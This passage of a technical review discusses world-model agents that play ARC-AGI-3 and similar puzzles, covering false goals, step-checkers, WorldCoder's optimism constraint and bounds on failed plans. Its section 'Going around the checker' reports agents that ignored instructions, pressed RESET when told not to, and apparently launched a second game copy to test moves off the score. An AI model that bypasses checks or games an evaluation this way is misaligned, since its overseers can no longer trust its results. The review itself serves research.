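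OPINE-World's logs contain similar episodes. In sp80, the agent planned to fill three cups at once. All three filled as predicted, but the reward was 0, and the agent noted that "'all cups filled' is NOT the win condition". In cn04, a version of the agent without its usual exploration guidance fitted coloured pieces together in one arrangement after another, sometimes matching its target to the pixel, but received no reward. It was still trying variations on the same idea more than 900 actions into the game.

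Some of these failures barely affect the scores. OPINE-World earned the full 100 points on sp80 despite the false goal. One reason is that the score for each level is capped. On the last level of a game called tr87, the human baseline was 146 actions, and Tycho with GPT-5.6 Sol used 24. It could have wasted another 112 actions on false plans and still earned the maximum of 115 points.

Lehmann and colleagues come closer to measuring false goals directly. They recorded how often the model predicted an ending for an ordinary action, meaning one that neither completed nor failed the level. The rate was 0.97 per cent when the actor wrote the model, 0.58 per cent when it asked the builder, and 0.59 per cent under automatic repair. Because nearly all actions are ordinary, these rates amount to roughly 100, 50 and 30 false endings, compared with about 31, 31 and 87 real endings that the models predicted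 correctly.

Under the first two of these policies, a predicted ending was wrong more often than it was right. Automatic repair did much better, which may be the best argument for it. The figures are rough, and they are not a count of false plans, because some of the false endings were predicted failures and the actor may not have consulted the model before acting.

### The check comes after the action

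A step-checker can detect a wrong prediction only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the result is fatal. In tu93, the model's explanation of why the enemy's cell was safe was wrong, and the player survived because the real rule happened to be harmless. If touching the enemy had killed the player, the check would have reported the same kind of mismatch, but only after the death.

Across the three policies that used a model, Lehmann and colleagues could test the Tycho models on 22 fatal actions for which a working model existed beforehand. The models predicted none of the deaths. By the end of the automatic repair run, the models classified all 20 recorded deaths correctly, so they had learned the rules from deaths that had already happened.

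When an agent dies in ARC-AGI-3, it has to reset and loses all its progress on the level. If the baseline for a level is 70 actions and an agent dies on its 60th, then restarts and finishes in 70 more, it has used 131 actions, counting the reset, and earns 29 points instead of 100. A robot that falls down a staircase may be too damaged to try again.

A planning method called Active Epistemic Control lets an agent use its model's predictions to rule out unpromising options, but the agent may commit to a plan only after it has observed the facts the plan depends on. Suppose a household robot predicts that a cup is in the cupboard. It can use this prediction to stop considering the other rooms, but it must open the cupboard before it commits to a plan that needs the cup. If the prediction is wrong, the robot finds out when it looks, rather than halfway through an impossible task.

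This stops helping in the corridor. The three-dash plan depends on a dash passing through a locked door, which the agent has never observed, so the agent is not allowed to commit to it. To see whether a dash can do this, the agent would have to go to cell 2 and dash at the door, which are the first two actions of the false plan. When an agent can learn a rule only by trying it, insisting on observation carries the same risk as checking afterwards. Ruling out options by prediction is also risky, because a pessimistic error could eliminate the only plan that works.

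### Matching screens, wrong state

A model's predicted screen can match the real one even when the model's state is wrong. Some ARC-AGI-3 games show only part of a larger map, and two places on the map can look identical. Moving right may reveal a wall in one place and an open path in the other. If the model's state has the wrong place, its predictions will still match the screen until a move reveals a difference between the two.

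Counters cause the same problem. In the version of the corridor with a hidden limit of five dashes, the first six actions of the plan have the predicted results. The seventh, a dash, fails because the agent has already used all five. The agent can still walk the remaining three cells, but it would lose a level that required a dash at that point.

Sometimes the screen shows a counter imprecisely. In tu93, a bar of 64 cells shows how many moves remain. If the level allows M moves, then after n moves 64 × (M − n) / M cells are lit, rounded to the nearest whole number. After one move the bar has 63 lit cells, which fits any limit from 43 to 127 moves. After two moves it has 61, which narrows the range to 43 to 51. If the true limit is 50 and the model assumes 51, the predicted bar is correct for eight moves and wrong at the ninth. A step-checker that compares the predicted bar with the real one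 would catch the error well before the moves run out.

But the systems allow a model to leave such displays out of the comparison. A Tycho model can mark cells as unknown, as the one for the seventh level of tu93 did with the bar. OPINE-World lets a program mask a timer if the masked area is a straight strip no more than two cells wide. A program that predicts everything except the exact length of a bar is still useful, and without these exceptions it would fail every test. However, the check then no longer covers the display that would reveal a wrong move limit. Tycho's automatic repair policy calls the builder if a model predicts fewer than 75 per cent of the cells, since a model that predicted almost nothing would almost never be wrong.

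### Going around the checker

A check protects an agent only if the agent uses it. Rodionov's agent can send actions straight to the game, without the plan executor, and the only safeguard is an instruction in the prompt not to. In the later comparison, agents were told to run the verification programs, but nothing enforced this either. The agents in these experiments did not always follow instructions. For example, Rodionov told them to leave RESET to the program that runs the game, but they sometimes pressed it anyway. In one GPT-5.4 run, a badly timed RESET restarted the whole game, and Rodionov discarded everything after it.

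An agent may also find a more accurate simulator than the one it wrote. In an early version of Rodionov's setup, one agent appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves that didn't count towards the score. A plan that works in that copy can't depend on a modelling error, because the copy is the real game. But testing plans this way defeats the purpose of the benchmark, so Rodionov changed the setup to block second copies.

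OPINE-World's main loop compares the result of every action with the prediction, regardless of why the agent took it. In Tycho, the actor sees the new screen after every action, but it can ignore the plan, and when it acts on its own reasoning there is no stored screen to compare with the new one.

The actor's freedom to use its own judgement is sometimes an advantage. With Opus 5, Tycho scored 100 although its final models matched only 70 per cent of the recorded transitions and wrongly predicted a completed level in 3.4 per cent of ordinary states. The actor followed the builder's advice in 109 of 129 cases and otherwise trusted its own judgement. An actor as strong as Opus 5 may recognise a bad plan before any check catches it, but a weaker one may ignore a good plan, or skip the comparison that would have kept it from acting on a false one.

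## Can it help an agent to believe a hopeful but wrong model?

WorldCoder, the 2024 agent by Tang and colleagues, deliberately risks the false plans that the precautions in the last section try to prevent or cut short. When several programs fit the record equally well, WorldCoder prefers one in which the goal is reachable, even if nothing in the record supports the rule that makes it reachable. If the rule is wrong, the agent finds out by trying the plan, and may learn something from the failure that would have taken much longer to discover through random moves.

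### Fit and optimism

WorldCoder's program has to meet two constraints, fit and optimism. Fit is the replay check with one addition, that the reward function must also predict whether the episode ended. For every recorded transition, with d equal to 1 if the episode ended and 0 if not,

T̂(s, a) = s′ and R̂(s, a, s′) = (r, d).

Optimism concerns things that have not happened yet. From the starting state s₀ of each episode, there must be some actions a₁, …, a_n and states s₁, …, s_n for which

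T̂(s_(i−1), a_i) = s_i at every step i, and R̂(s_(n−1), a_n, s_n) = (r, 1) with r > 0.

A planner must be able to reach a reward inside the program and end the episode there. If it can't, the system sends the program back to the language model for revision, as it does after a failed replay check.

Fitting the recorded transitions still takes priority over having a route to the reward. To decide which draft to revise next, the system scores each one by the share of requirements it meets, and it counts routes only if the draft fits every transition. With 40 transitions and 3 starting states, there are 43 requirements. A draft that fits 39 transitions and has a route from every start scores 39/43, or 0.91. A draft that fits all 40 but has no route scores 40/43, or 0.93, and one that fits all 40 and has a route from every start scores 1.

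An agent that has never earned a reward has to invent one to meet the optimism constraint. In an example from Tang and colleagues, the goal is "open the door with the key" and the agent has not yet found the key. The program might wrongly give a reward for touching the key, but this sends the agent to the key, which it needs anyway. When the agent touches the key and earns nothing, the fit constraint rules out that guess and the language model has to make another.

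### Four failed plans in a locked room

Tang and colleagues print the full history of one run in MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles with keys, doors and boxes. The agent has to pick up a box behind a locked door. From its first random moves, it learns only how to turn. GPT-4 then adds a rule for walking forward, which the agent has never managed to do, but leaves out the fact that doors can be locked.

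1. The agent tries to walk through the locked door and stays where it is. The corrected program has no route to the box, so GPT-4 invents rules for picking things up, dropping them and opening doors.
2. The invented rule lets the agent pick up only what lies in its own cell, so it tries to step onto the key, and the key blocks it. GPT-4 now guesses that the agent can pick up an object in front of it, which is right.
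3. The agent tries to open the door, and the result corrects a detail of the door rule.
4. The agent tries to pick up the box while still holding the key. It learns that it can carry only one thing, drops the key and succeeds.

The run took at most 100 actions. Without the optimism constraint, WorldCoder did not solve this puzzle. Neither did PPO, a standard model-free learning algorithm, after 300 million actions.

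### How many failures can there be?

Tang and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of actions. If the agent always plans optimally in a program that meets both constraints, it reaches the goal within

D × (K + 1)

actions. D, the diameter, describes the real environment. For each pair of states there is a shortest route from one to the other, and D is the length of the longest of these routes. K describes the set of programs the agent might write. A set of observations is *mutually independent* if, for each observation, some program gets that one wrong and all the others right, and K is the size of the largest such set.

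With D = 20 and K = 10, the limit is 20 × 11 = 220 actions. Each failed plan gives the agent an observation that contradicts a program that fitted everything before it, which can happen at most K times. The agent therefore fails at most ten times, each failure takes at most 20 actions, and the eleventh plan succeeds if the first ten fail. Random exploration may need exponentially more actions to find an observation that exposes the program's error.

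The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, because no deterministic program can fit two different outcomes of the same action in the same state. *One Life to Learn* (2025) uses WorldCoder as a baseline in a game with random events to see how a single deterministic program performs there. The proof also assumes that the agent could write a program that captures the true rules. Python can express almost any rule, but a program that receives only the visible state can't count hidden dashes. Finally, the proof assumes that the language model finds a program that meets both constraints, but Aguilar Martín's failed repairs show that it may not.

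The planner must also be optimal. WorldCoder could not solve Sokoban levels with five or more boxes, and Tang and colleagues attribute this to planning, since the program had the right rules.

Finally, D must be finite. In Sokoban, a player who pushes a box into a corner can never get it out, so no route leads back to the earlier states and D is infinite. Even a harmless change can make D infinite, as in the corridor, where an agent that has picked up the key can't return to a state without it. If the game allows restarts, counting a restart as an action makes D finite again, but the agent then has to repeat its moves.

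Two further steps in the proof don't hold in general. One is the claim that a failed plan takes at most D actions. D measures routes in the real game, while the planner follows the shortest route in its program, which may be much longer. Suppose 100 cells form a ring, and the agent can either step to a neighbouring cell or click on any cell to jump there. Every cell is one click away, so D is 1. If the program wrongly predicts that clicks do nothing, the agent walks 50 steps to the opposite cell and never notices the mistake. With only two candidate programs, one for each version of the click rule, K is at most 2 and the limit is 3 actions. Replacing D with the length of the longest plan the planner can return fixes this.

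The proof also relies on each new counterexample enlarging the set of mutually independent observations, which does not always happen. Suppose the agent can jump gaps of up to L cells, where L is actually 1 but could be anything from 1 to 10. A hopeful program starts with L = 10, and the agent fails at a gap of ten cells, then nine, and so on down to two, for nine failures in all. These observations are not independent, because a failure at nine cells implies a failure at ten. K is only 2 here, so the theorem would allow only two failures. The proof should instead use the length of the longest sequence in which each observation can contradict a program that fits all the earlier ones. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021), a paper on learning theory, compares two measures that differ in the same way and notes that the one that ignores order can be arbitrarily smaller.

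The argument works with both changes, provided the program always produces a plan from the agent's current position. But the limit can then be far higher than 220.

### WorldCoder with and without optimism

In 2024, Tang and colleagues tested the constraint with GPT-4 in three environments. It made little difference in Sokoban, where each box pushed onto a target earned a reward and random moves earned some of those rewards early on.

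In MiniGrid, reward comes only at the end. WorldCoder played five tasks there, either from scratch each time or in sequence, carrying its program over from one task to the next. From scratch, it solved the harder tasks only with the optimism constraint. In sequence, the constraint helped when the goal changed but the rules did not, for example from "use the key to open the door and get to the goal" to "open the door". Tang and colleagues compared the constraint with asking GPT-4 to write a reward function for the new goal. That approach struggled because GPT-4 sometimes got the function wrong and was not prompted to correct it. The constraint sends a reward function back for correction if no plan can satisfy it.

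The third environment was AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks such as heating food and putting it away. Without the constraint, WorldCoder earned no reward on any of the tasks. With it, the agent typically finished a task in the first episode, after about 20 exploratory steps, and used later episodes for small corrections.

Optimism mattered where reward was rare, which fits the theory. But the experiments covered only a few small environments, and each AlfWorld result is an average of three runs. Part of the success also comes from GPT-4 guessing well. Tang and colleagues say it almost certainly knew Sokoban from its training data, and it probably knew something about keys and doors as well. Hopeful guesses are useful only if they are often nearly right, so an agent with a weaker language model, or in a less familiar game, might fail many more times before it succeeds.

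### What later agents kept

*Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses optimism in guessing the goal rather than in the world model. (Ellis worked on both WorldCoder and Twin.) Twin plays ARC-AGI-3, and its control program blocks every scored action until the code reproduces the whole record. The code doesn't have to contain a route to the goal. When the search finds none, Twin looks for reachable states that seem like progress, for instance because a colour appears or disappears. The language model writes a goal test for the most promising one, and the agent goes there to see whether the level ends. If it doesn't, Twin never proposes that state again.

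The hopeful guess is therefore about the goal, not the rules of movement. This makes sense in games where every action gives evidence about movement but only completing a level gives evidence about the goal.

Twin, using GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 179 of the 183 public levels and scored 93.3. Its first guess at the goal was right on 156 of the levels it completed, but at least 154 of those 179 were later levels of a game, where earlier wins had already shown what to look for. The same language model scored 61.1 in an ordinary coding agent. That agent lacked Twin's world model, replay check, planner and step-by-step checking, so the difference in scores doesn't show how much the guessed goals contributed.

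OPINE-World doesn't invent a goal before it completes its first level, but after that it uses much the same test as WorldCoder. In one of its games, Courtis and colleagues show a planner that returns a path as soon as the learned reward function gives a positive reward and marks the level as done.

### When the search finds no plan

WorldCoder's optimism constraint also catches the worst pessimistic errors, because it requires the language model to revise any program that leaves no plan at all.

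*Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes TheoryCoder, which responds to the same signal by experimenting. TheoryCoder plans on two levels. A person supplies abstract actions such as "push a box into a hole", each with its conditions and effects, and a standard planner arranges them into an outline. Breadth-first search in the synthesized program then looks for the individual moves that carry out each part of the outline.

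If the search finds no moves that work, TheoryCoder treats the program as probably wrong. It first compares earlier predictions with what happened and prompts the language model to fix any mismatch. If that isn't enough, it tries abstract actions that are possible in the current situation, whether or not they lead towards the goal, and gives the language model the results.

*Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player pushes words around to change the rules, shows why this helps. In one level, the player has to form the sentence "rock is flag", which turns a rock into a flag. A program without that rule may offer no way to reach a flag. When TheoryCoder forms the sentence as an experiment, it sees the rock become a flag, and the language model adds the rule. In another level, the player clears a path by pushing rocks into goop, which destroys both. GPT-4o needed four attempts to write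 that rule correctly, because at first its code removed the rock but left the goop.

These tests were mild, since TheoryCoder called the language model only seven times across 13 levels of the game, and four of those calls were for the goop level. TheoryCoder's inference also depends on the search running long enough, as Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge. A pessimistic program that leaves a detour open, like the one that returned the 12-action plan in the corridor, never triggers that inference.

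An empty search result can also be correct. In Sokoban, for example, the puzzle has no solution once a player pushes a box into a corner. Ahmed and colleagues avoided such dead ends with a hand-written condition that no box may be stuck after a push.

*Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes TheoryCoder-2, which writes its own abstract actions and keeps the same cycle of repair and experiment. Its world model starts as an empty function in which no action changes anything, and the agent fills it in by correcting prediction errors. That starting point is about as pessimistic as a model can be. Over 13 tasks, TheoryCoder-2 used 121,529 language-model tokens, against 437,719 for the researchers' own version of WorldCoder. Their description of that version doesn't mention the optimism constraint, so the comparison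 is weak evidence about the effect of optimism.

### Assuming the worst

A cautious agent does the opposite and assumes the worst wherever its model is untested. The absorbing states and uncertainty penalties used with neural models are versions of this. For code, the contrast is easiest to see with a set M of programs that all fit the record. Write J_m(π) for the value of plan π in program m. An optimistic agent chooses the plan with the highest value in its most favourable program,

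max over π of (max over m in M of J_m(π)),

and a cautious agent chooses the plan with the highest value in its least favourable program,

max over π of (min over m in M of J_m(π)).

Suppose M contains two corridor programs, one that lets a dash pass the locked door and one that doesn't. The three-dash plan is worth 0.81 in the first and 0 in the second. The 8-action plan is worth about 0.48 in both. The optimistic agent dashes at the door, and the cautious agent fetches the key and wins without a mistake.

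Caution works here because M is small. The agent has never held the key, so the record also fits a program in which the key doesn't open the door. If M includes that program, every plan has a worst case of 0, and the cautious agent has no reason to move, as with the absorbing states.

### When to try the hopeful plan

If the agent already has a reliable plan, it can compare costs. Let p be the probability that the hopeful plan works, s the number of actions it saves if it does, and c the number of actions wasted if it doesn't. Trying it lowers the expected number of actions if

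p > c / (c + s).

In the corridor, the three-dash plan saves 5 actions if it works and wastes 2 if it fails, so it is worth trying if p is above 2/7, or about 0.29. If the fatal step comes 60 actions into a level and the agent then has to press RESET, c is 61. With the same saving, the threshold rises to 0.92. For a robot that could break itself, c may be so large that no realistic p is enough.

Whether to try the shortcut also depends on the scoring rule. With a human baseline of 8 actions, the reliable corridor plan earns 100 points, a successful shortcut earns the maximum of 115, and a failed shortcut followed by the reliable plan earns 64. Trying the shortcut first therefore raises the expected score only if p is above 0.71. This threshold ignores what the agent learns about doors, which may save actions on later levels.

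When an agent has no reliable plan and its mistakes use few actions and can be undone, optimism is the obvious choice, though it can still take many actions. The fourth level of sc25, an ARC-AGI-3 game, has a hidden countdown, so Twin could test each idea about the right order of moves only by playing it out. It spent 647 of its 701 actions in the game on that level. Skoutnev and colleagues report a score of 32.7 there, lower than the 44.8 of the plain coding agent, which got further by trial and error.

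An agent can be hopeful about some things and cautious about others. A household robot could assume that an untried drawer will open and that an untried staircase is dangerous. But it has to know beforehand which actions it can't undo, and Tycho's models predicted none of the foreseeable deaths. The language model's general knowledge may help. In the program for the locked room, GPT-4 listed lava among the objects that block the agent's way, although the puzzle has no lava. The rule is wrong, because stepping into lava in MiniGrid ends the episode, but a planner that treats lava as a wall will never plan a route through it.
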